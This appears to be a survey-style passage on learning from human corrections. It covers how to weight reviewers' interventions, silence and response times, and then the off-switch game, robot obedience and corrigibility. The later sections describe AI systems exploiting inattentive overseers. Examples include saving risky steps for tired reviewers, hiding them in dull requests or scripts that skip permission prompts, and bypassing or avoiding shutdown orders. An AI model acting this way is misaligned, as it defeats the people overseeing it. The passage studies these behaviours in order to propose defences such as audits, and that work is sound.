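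Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, trust some parts of a correction more than others. When people correct a robot that is plugging in a charger, they may all move it to the same height but approach from different sides. BEE learns the average correction and how much it varies in each direction of movement. It then limits the average of

(robot's movement − predicted human movement)²/variance

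over all directions. A deviation of 1 cm counts as 4 where corrections typically vary by 0.5 cm, but only 0.25 where they vary by 2 cm. The robot therefore has to stay close to people where they agree and can look for something better where they don't.

BEE succeeded 91.2% of the time on average across three real tasks and one simulated one. An earlier method that mixed corrections with other data succeeded 57.5% of the time, although it nearly matched BEE on the charging task after three times as much practice. People also intervened less with BEE on all three real tasks.

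But consistent corrections can still be bad ones. If a supervisor always takes over late and jerks the arm upwards, BEE will keep the robot close to that habit. As in Sirius, half of each training batch comes from human corrections, so a few needless ones could have a large effect once necessary corrections become rare. Zhao and colleagues update the model of human corrections slowly because, with few examples, it can underestimate how much people vary.

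Other methods use the same takeovers differently. *EXPO-FT* (2026), which Q-OIL's two-arm tests built on, replaces only the movements that the person overrode and keeps the rest of the robot's planned sequence. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) contrasts two more methods. APO treats an intervention as a preference for one action over another. Hi-ORS keeps corrected attempts only if they succeed. This removes failed corrections but not needless ones, since a robot that was doing fine will usually still succeed after an interruption.

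People rarely correct a reliable system, so it helps if the system learns more from each correction. In *OopsieRecover* (2026), the person briefly explains the correction in words, and an AI model generates a rule that fits both the explanation and the movement, such as not tilting a mug while putting it down. With five to eight corrections per task, average progress through real tasks reached 61.0%, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. The rules also worked with new objects and scenes.

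When a system learns so much from so few examples, each mistaken example does more harm. If a company drew eight corrections at random from the middle row of the 10,000-action example, about three would be needless, and from the last row about seven. The explanations offer some protection, because a person who has to say what the system did wrong may realize it did nothing wrong. The company can also check the explanations before the system applies a mistaken rule to new situations.

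## Deciding how much inattentive feedback should count

If a company can tell roughly when a reviewer was paying attention, it could give less weight in training to feedback from periods of low engagement. Discounting all of this feedback equally would waste good evidence, because inattention makes a reviewer's corrections far less unreliable than it makes their silence.

### The weight of an intervention and of silence

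Before anyone reviews an action, the odds that it is wrong are p/(1 − p). Reviewers intervene in a share q of errors and a share f of correct actions, so by Bayes' rule an intervention multiplies those odds by q/f. Silence multiplies them by (1 − q)/(1 − f), which is below 1 for any reviewer who does better than chance. A learning system can add the logarithms of these factors as weights, using ln(q/f) for an intervention and ln((1 − q)/(1 − f)) for silence.

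| Reviewer | Catch rate q | False-intervention rate f | Weight of an intervention | Weight of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 80% | 0.1% | 6.7 | −1.61 |
| Inattentive | 10% | 0.1% | 4.6 | −0.10 |
| Inattentive and careless | 10% | 2% | 1.6 | −0.09 |

When q falls from 80% to 10%, silence loses about 94% of its weight as evidence, while an intervention loses only about 31%. An intervention by the inattentive reviewer still multiplies the odds of an error by 100. It becomes weak evidence only if inattention also makes the reviewer reject more sound actions. If that raises f to 2%, an intervention multiplies the odds by just five.

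A company should therefore usually discount silence first, and discount corrections only where false interventions rise. (Even a heavy weight has to overcome the low starting odds of an error in a reliable system, which is why most corrections in its log can be mistaken.)

Getting the weight of silence wrong can reverse what a system learns. Suppose a coding agent makes the same mistake 20 times, and an inattentive reviewer refuses it twice. With the correct weights, the evidence adds up to about +7, strongly in favor of an error. A system that assumed an attentive reviewer would arrive at about −16 and treat the mistake as almost certainly sound. (Both totals assume that the reviewer misses errors at random.)

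### How the person is inattentive

A fall in q can come with a higher f, a lower one or no change.

Someone who reads half of the commands and approves the rest unread has half the catch rate and half the false-intervention rate of a full reader. If the full reader has rates of 80% and 0.1%, the skimmer has 40% and 0.05%. The ratio is 800 for both, so the skimmer's interventions deserve full weight, as anyone who objects to a command has presumably looked at it. The skimmer's silence is weaker evidence, with a log-likelihood ratio (natural log) of −0.51 instead of −1.61.

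When a reviewer demands stronger evidence because errors are rare, each of their objections should count for more. The ideal reviewer described earlier went from catching 84% of errors and rejecting 16% of sound actions to catching 10% of errors and rejecting 0.05% of sound actions. The weight of that reviewer's objections rises from 1.7 to 5.3. By contrast, a person who refuses 3% of commands at random gives no information by objecting or by staying silent.

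A low engagement score for an afternoon is therefore a poor reason to discount a correction made then. The company should measure f at times of low engagement instead of assuming that it rises. A test of 500 actions known to be sound is enough to detect a large rise. A reviewer would raise an average of about 0.5 false objections per test if f were 0.1%, and about 10 if it were 2%.

These weights also apply only to whether the system's action was wrong, not to whether the person's correction is worth copying.

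### Choosing between two answers

Companies also train language models by having people choose the better of two answers, where there is no silence to discount. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models how attention affects such choices. The log odds that someone picks the first answer are

η + βΔ,

where Δ is how much better the first answer would seem after careful thought, β is the person's attention to the comparison, and η is a default pull, such as a liking for longer answers. If people split evenly, the answers may be equally good, or one may have a serious flaw that nobody looked hard enough to find.

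When people are close to evenly split, the information each choice gives about Δ is proportional to β². Someone paying half as much attention must therefore make about four times as many choices to provide the same information.

Uneven attention can also produce a wrong ranking even when the majority picks the better answer in every comparison. Suppose A is the best of three answers and C the worst. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60%, and B over C 88%, because C's flaw is easy to see next to B. The standard method, which fits one score to each answer, ranks B above A because B beat C by such a wide margin. Collecting more choices of the same kind wouldn't help.

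Xing found a possible sign of uneven attention in 15,001 votes comparing language models on the website Chatbot Arena. No single set of scores for the models could explain the votes, even allowing for chance. Uneven attention would produce this pattern, but so could differences in voters' tastes and questions.

If a company knew β, it could correct for it. But Xing also proved that choices alone can't separate attention from value, because strong attention to a small difference produces the same choices as weak attention to a large one. The company therefore needs other evidence about the person.

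### Estimating each reviewer's reliability

Planted errors are the most direct source, since the company knows the right answers. When several people review the same actions, it can also estimate their reliability without knowing any answers, using a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the calculation, which for approving or refusing actions works like this:

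1. Make a first guess at which actions were wrong, for example by majority vote.
2. Use the guesses to estimate each reviewer's q and f.
3. Recalculate the probability that each action was wrong, giving each response the weight that its author's q and f imply.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates settle.

Suppose 5% of actions are wrong, each of three reviewers rejects 1% of sound actions, and one reviewer objects to an action. If each reviewer catches 80% of errors, the chance that the action is wrong is only about 15%, because two good reviewers saw no problem. If the objector catches 80% but the other two catch just 30% each, the chance is about 68%. A majority vote would approve the action in both cases.

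Estimating q and f separately matters. In simulated votes for *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), Dawid and Skene's model was six to seven percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. A rule that gave each person a single reliability score barely beat the majority. The model's lead grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when the simulated people missed targets more often than they raised false alarms, as one would expect inattentive reviewers to do.

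Like a majority vote, a model that combines several reviewers' judgments works best when the reviewers miss different errors. If every reviewer misses the same error, the model gives a high probability that a bad action was sound. A related model, GLAD, accounts for some items being harder than others, which helps when reviewers sometimes disagree about the hard ones. Both models rely on comparing reviewers, so they are of little use when there is only one, such as the driver of a partly automated car.

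*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a way to estimate how attentive each user is when users see different questions. A chatbot shows the user one answer from a strong model and one from a weaker model. If careful people prefer the strong model's answer 90% of the time, a user who pays attention half the time and otherwise picks at random will pick it 70% of the time. The company can then estimate each user's attention from how often they pick the strong model's answer.

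Cai and Li tested this with 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. Compared with training on everyone, training on only the most attentive 80% raised the resulting model's win rate against its starting version by one to six percentage points. Stricter filters eventually did worse because they left too little data. The method also assumes that a person's attention stays constant, so it would miss a reviewer who starts the day careful and later becomes careless.

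Another option is to adjust people's weights once the right answer is known. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) describes a scheme that reduces each person's weight after every round in proportion to their squared error. Hao and Duan designed it for people who deliberately misreport their views, and tested it on synthetic data. When supervisors are inattentive, though, a company often never learns about the errors they all missed, so the scheme can't adjust weights for those errors.

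### What a fast answer means

Companies can record response times for free, but a fast answer can come from carelessness or from an easy choice.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a model from psychology in which evidence builds up, with random noise, until it reaches a barrier and the person decides. The evidence builds at an average speed v, which is higher when one option is clearly better. The height of the barrier, a, is greater for a more cautious person. The chance of choosing the better option is 1/(1 + e^(−2av)), and the average decision time is (a/v) × tanh(av). The values of v and a in this table are invented.

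| Person and choice | v | a | Average decision time | Chooses the better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious person, easy choice | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 s | 99.8% |
| Cautious person, hard choice | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 s | 82% |
| Hasty person, hard choice | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.76 s | 71% |

The cautious person takes almost the same time to make an easy choice as the hasty person takes to make a hard one, but the cautious person's choice is nearly always right and the hasty person's is wrong 29% of the time.

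Work on preference learning mostly treats speed as a sign of a strong preference, which would give a fast answer more weight. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits* uses people's choices and response times to estimate v/a, the strength of a preference divided by the person's caution in answering. This works if a stays constant. If someone becomes hasty halfway through a session, a falls and v/a rises, so their preferences seem to have grown stronger. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) offers a method in which small errors in the timing model don't bias what the system learns, but a reviewer who stops reading causes a large error.

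Real response times have given mixed results. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so their times reflected how hard the choice was. In *ResponseRank* (2025), by Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, response times did not help to judge how strongly people preferred one language-model answer to another, even when the researchers compared each person's times only with that person's other times. The annotators were also answering other questions at the time, which may have hidden the pattern. Agreement between annotators worked better and raised the trained model's benchmark score by three percentage points.

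Gaze is ambiguous too. In the bar experiment, each extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it. Looking longer may have led the person to choose that bar, or they may already have been about to choose it and looked at it for that reason.

Response time is most useful for showing that someone wasn't paying attention. An approval too fast for anyone to have read the command should count for almost nothing. A ten-second delay is weaker evidence of care, because the person may have been doing something else. A half-second refusal may still be sound if the command plainly wipes a disk.

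### Feedback that changes as the learner improves

People may also give less or harsher feedback because the learner has changed. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) found that people's ratings depend on the learner's current behavior. The survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) reports that researchers had people watch good, average or bad performers.

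The paper's learning method, COACH, treats a rating as a judgement of how much better or worse an action was than the learner's usual standard. Suppose an action is worth 6 points. A trainer may praise it when the learner usually earns 4 and criticize it when the learner usually earns 7. A reliability model that assumes the same action should get the same rating would classify this trainer as inconsistent, even though the trainer was paying close attention. However, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can learn poorly from several natural kinds of feedback. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for three of them.

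TAMER is another system that learns from people's ratings. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues report in *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* that its trainers give plenty of feedback early on and very little afterwards. The decline may come partly from boredom and partly from satisfaction with a learner that no longer needs help.

A company can try to keep trainers interested instead of discounting the feedback of bored ones. *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) proposed two interfaces for this purpose. Earlier research had found that telling trainers how their agent ranked against other people's could greatly affect their engagement. But more feedback isn't always better, because a trainer who is competing for a high rank may start to object to things that were fine, which would raise f.

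### Reasons to be wary of discounting

Every measure of engagement will misjudge some people. Treating an inattentive reviewer as attentive is the worse mistake, because the system learns to repeat errors. The opposite mistake slows learning, since the system needs about 15 silences to learn what it should have learned from one. When engagement is uncertain, it is therefore safer to give silence too little weight than too much.

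Removing annotators altogether is riskier. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) filtered out the annotators whose answers were most inconsistent, which reversed the majority's judgement about harmfulness on 18.6% of prompts. The filter may well have removed noise, but a change that large means the person choosing the filter can change the outcome for many prompts.

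Discounting inattentive feedback could also discard the only report of a rare error. Suppose one kind of error occurs once in 10,000 actions. Over 100,000 actions, a reviewer with a q of 10% and an f of 0.1% would report one of the ten errors and raise about 100 false objections. Filtering out this reviewer would lose that report. A careful colleague who spent five minutes on each objection could check all 101 in about eight and a half hours and find the error. Finding one by checking actions at random would take around 10,000 reviews. Low engagement is therefore a better reason to get a second opinion on an objection than to ignore it.

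Safety researchers worry most about the objection that a learner might gain from inattentive overseers. If training subtracts a point for each intervention, as RLIF does, the learner loses an average of 0.8 points per error with the attentive reviewer and 0.1 with the inattentive one. Cutting the weight of inattentive interventions by 31% would reduce the second figure to 0.07 and make the problem slightly worse. A capable system might then learn to save risky steps for the end of the day, or to hide them in long, dull requests.

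### The off-switch game

A system that can judge how reliable its overseer is might also use that judgement to decide whether to obey. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues studied this with a simple model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot wants to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. If the person always decides correctly, the robot never does better by bypassing the switch, because the person stops only bad actions.

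An imperfect person changes the result. Suppose a sound action is worth G and an error does harm H, and the action is worth taking on average. Letting the person decide prevents pqH of harm and wastes (1 − p)fG of value. The robot therefore does better by deferring only if

q/f > (1 − p)G/(pH).

The left side, q/f, also sets the weight of an intervention. If 1% of actions are errors and an error does ten times as much harm as a sound action does good, q/f has to exceed 9.9. The ratio is 800 for the attentive reviewer and 100 for the inattentive one, so both are above the threshold. It is only 5 for the reviewer who is both inattentive and careless, so the robot would do better to bypass that person.

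The required q/f rises as the robot becomes more reliable. If only one action in 10,000 is an error, q/f has to exceed about 1,000, and the robot would do better by its own estimate if it bypassed even the attentive reviewer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They suggest making robots suitably uncertain about what people want, but found that a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies is less useful.

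The same difficulty arises in other work. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which a system that learns people's values will shut down when asked. One is that people never ask for an unnecessary shutdown, which means f is zero. The off-switch game also assumes that somebody is always there to decide. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps and drops that assumption.

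### Obedience when the robot's model is wrong

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compared a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to work out what the person wants and acts on that. If the person sometimes gives bad orders and the robot's model of people is right, the second robot does better. Worse orders eventually make its advantage larger, but the advantage takes longer to appear because worse orders are harder to learn from.

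This gives the robot a reason to disobey an inattentive person, but not to make the person inattentive. Milli and colleagues compared obedience with disobedience for the same person, and their robot had no way to distract anyone.

Their results also depend heavily on the robot's model. When the model left out something the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Including irrelevant considerations was safer, because it made the robot more obedient. They suggest having the robot obey at first while checking whether its model can explain the orders it receives, and keep obeying if the model can't.

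Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replied that a faulty robot may also be wrong about whether it is faulty. If it can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action, it will seem to predict the person's orders perfectly during the initial period, then choose the bad action forever.

Carey also built games in which the robot has a 10% chance of a programming error that reverses part of its goal. In half of those cases, the error leads to a loss of 50.

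| Design | Result for the person |
|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey a shutdown order | Negative on average, because the faulty robot ignores the order |
| The robot always obeys the order | 0.9 on average with the right orders |
| The robot always obeys but can avoid situations where the order is possible | Negative on average, because the faulty robot avoids them |
| The robot gets a large reward for shutting down | Zero, because the working robot shuts down too |

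The probabilities and losses are invented, so the figure of 0.9 is not evidence about real systems. But the games show that a stop order is most needed when the robot's judgement has failed, and that judgement is then the worst way to decide whether to obey. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify, and a system with no incentive to remove or avoid it.

### Obeying every stop and weighting the feedback later

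Under one proposal, the system obeys every stop immediately, whoever gives it and however distracted they seem, and people decide later how much the stop should count in training. A wrong estimate of how attentive the person was could then distort the next version of the system, but it couldn't make the current version ignore a correct stop.

The drawback is some needless stops. Over 10,000 actions, the careless reviewer with an f of 2% would cause about 200. At a minute each, they would take up a little over three hours of work, a small loss if one of the other stops saves a database.

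To obey a stop command, the AI must move to a safe state, which may not mean halting immediately. The toddler is a problem of access, which the car maker can solve by deciding in advance who can reach the switch. The rule covers only stops, so the AI should not automatically act on an inattentive person's approval or an order to go ahead with something dangerous.

Carey's third design is a harder test, because obedience is useless if the system can avoid being stopped. A coding agent might learn to put risky steps inside a script that runs without a permission prompt. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes giving safety goals strict priority over the task, so that no success at the task can make up for interfering with a shutdown. That would help only if training instilled those priorities.

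Waiting until later also doesn't remove the learner's gain from inattention, because the learner still receives fewer penalties when errors go unnoticed. Dividing each penalty by q, the reviewer's chance of correcting an error, would cancel that gain. The penalty would be 1.25 points for an intervention by the attentive reviewer and 10 for one by the inattentive reviewer, so the learner would lose one point per error on average with either. A correction from an inattentive person would then count slightly less as evidence about one action but much more as a penalty. However, this method requires a good estimate of q, and it magnifies the effect of false interventions. If f, the chance of an intervention on a sound action, is 2% and q is 10%, the learner would lose an average of 0.2 points per sound action.

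A more reliable remedy is to base penalties on random audits by careful people, and the learner must have no influence over which actions they check. The company should also store the original feedback with a record of the conditions under which it was given, so that it can change the weights if its measure of engagement turns out to be poor. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) lists a person's exhaustion among the conditions that a description of feedback can include.

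The same audits can show whether a learner has begun to exploit inattention. If the system errs in 1% of actions when reviewers are alert and 3% when they are tired, it may have learned to take risks when it is less likely to be stopped. Harder work arriving later in the day could also explain the difference. To find out which, the company could assign an alert second reviewer to randomly chosen sessions, let the system detect that the reviewer is there, and compare its error rate before any intervention with the rate in other sessions.
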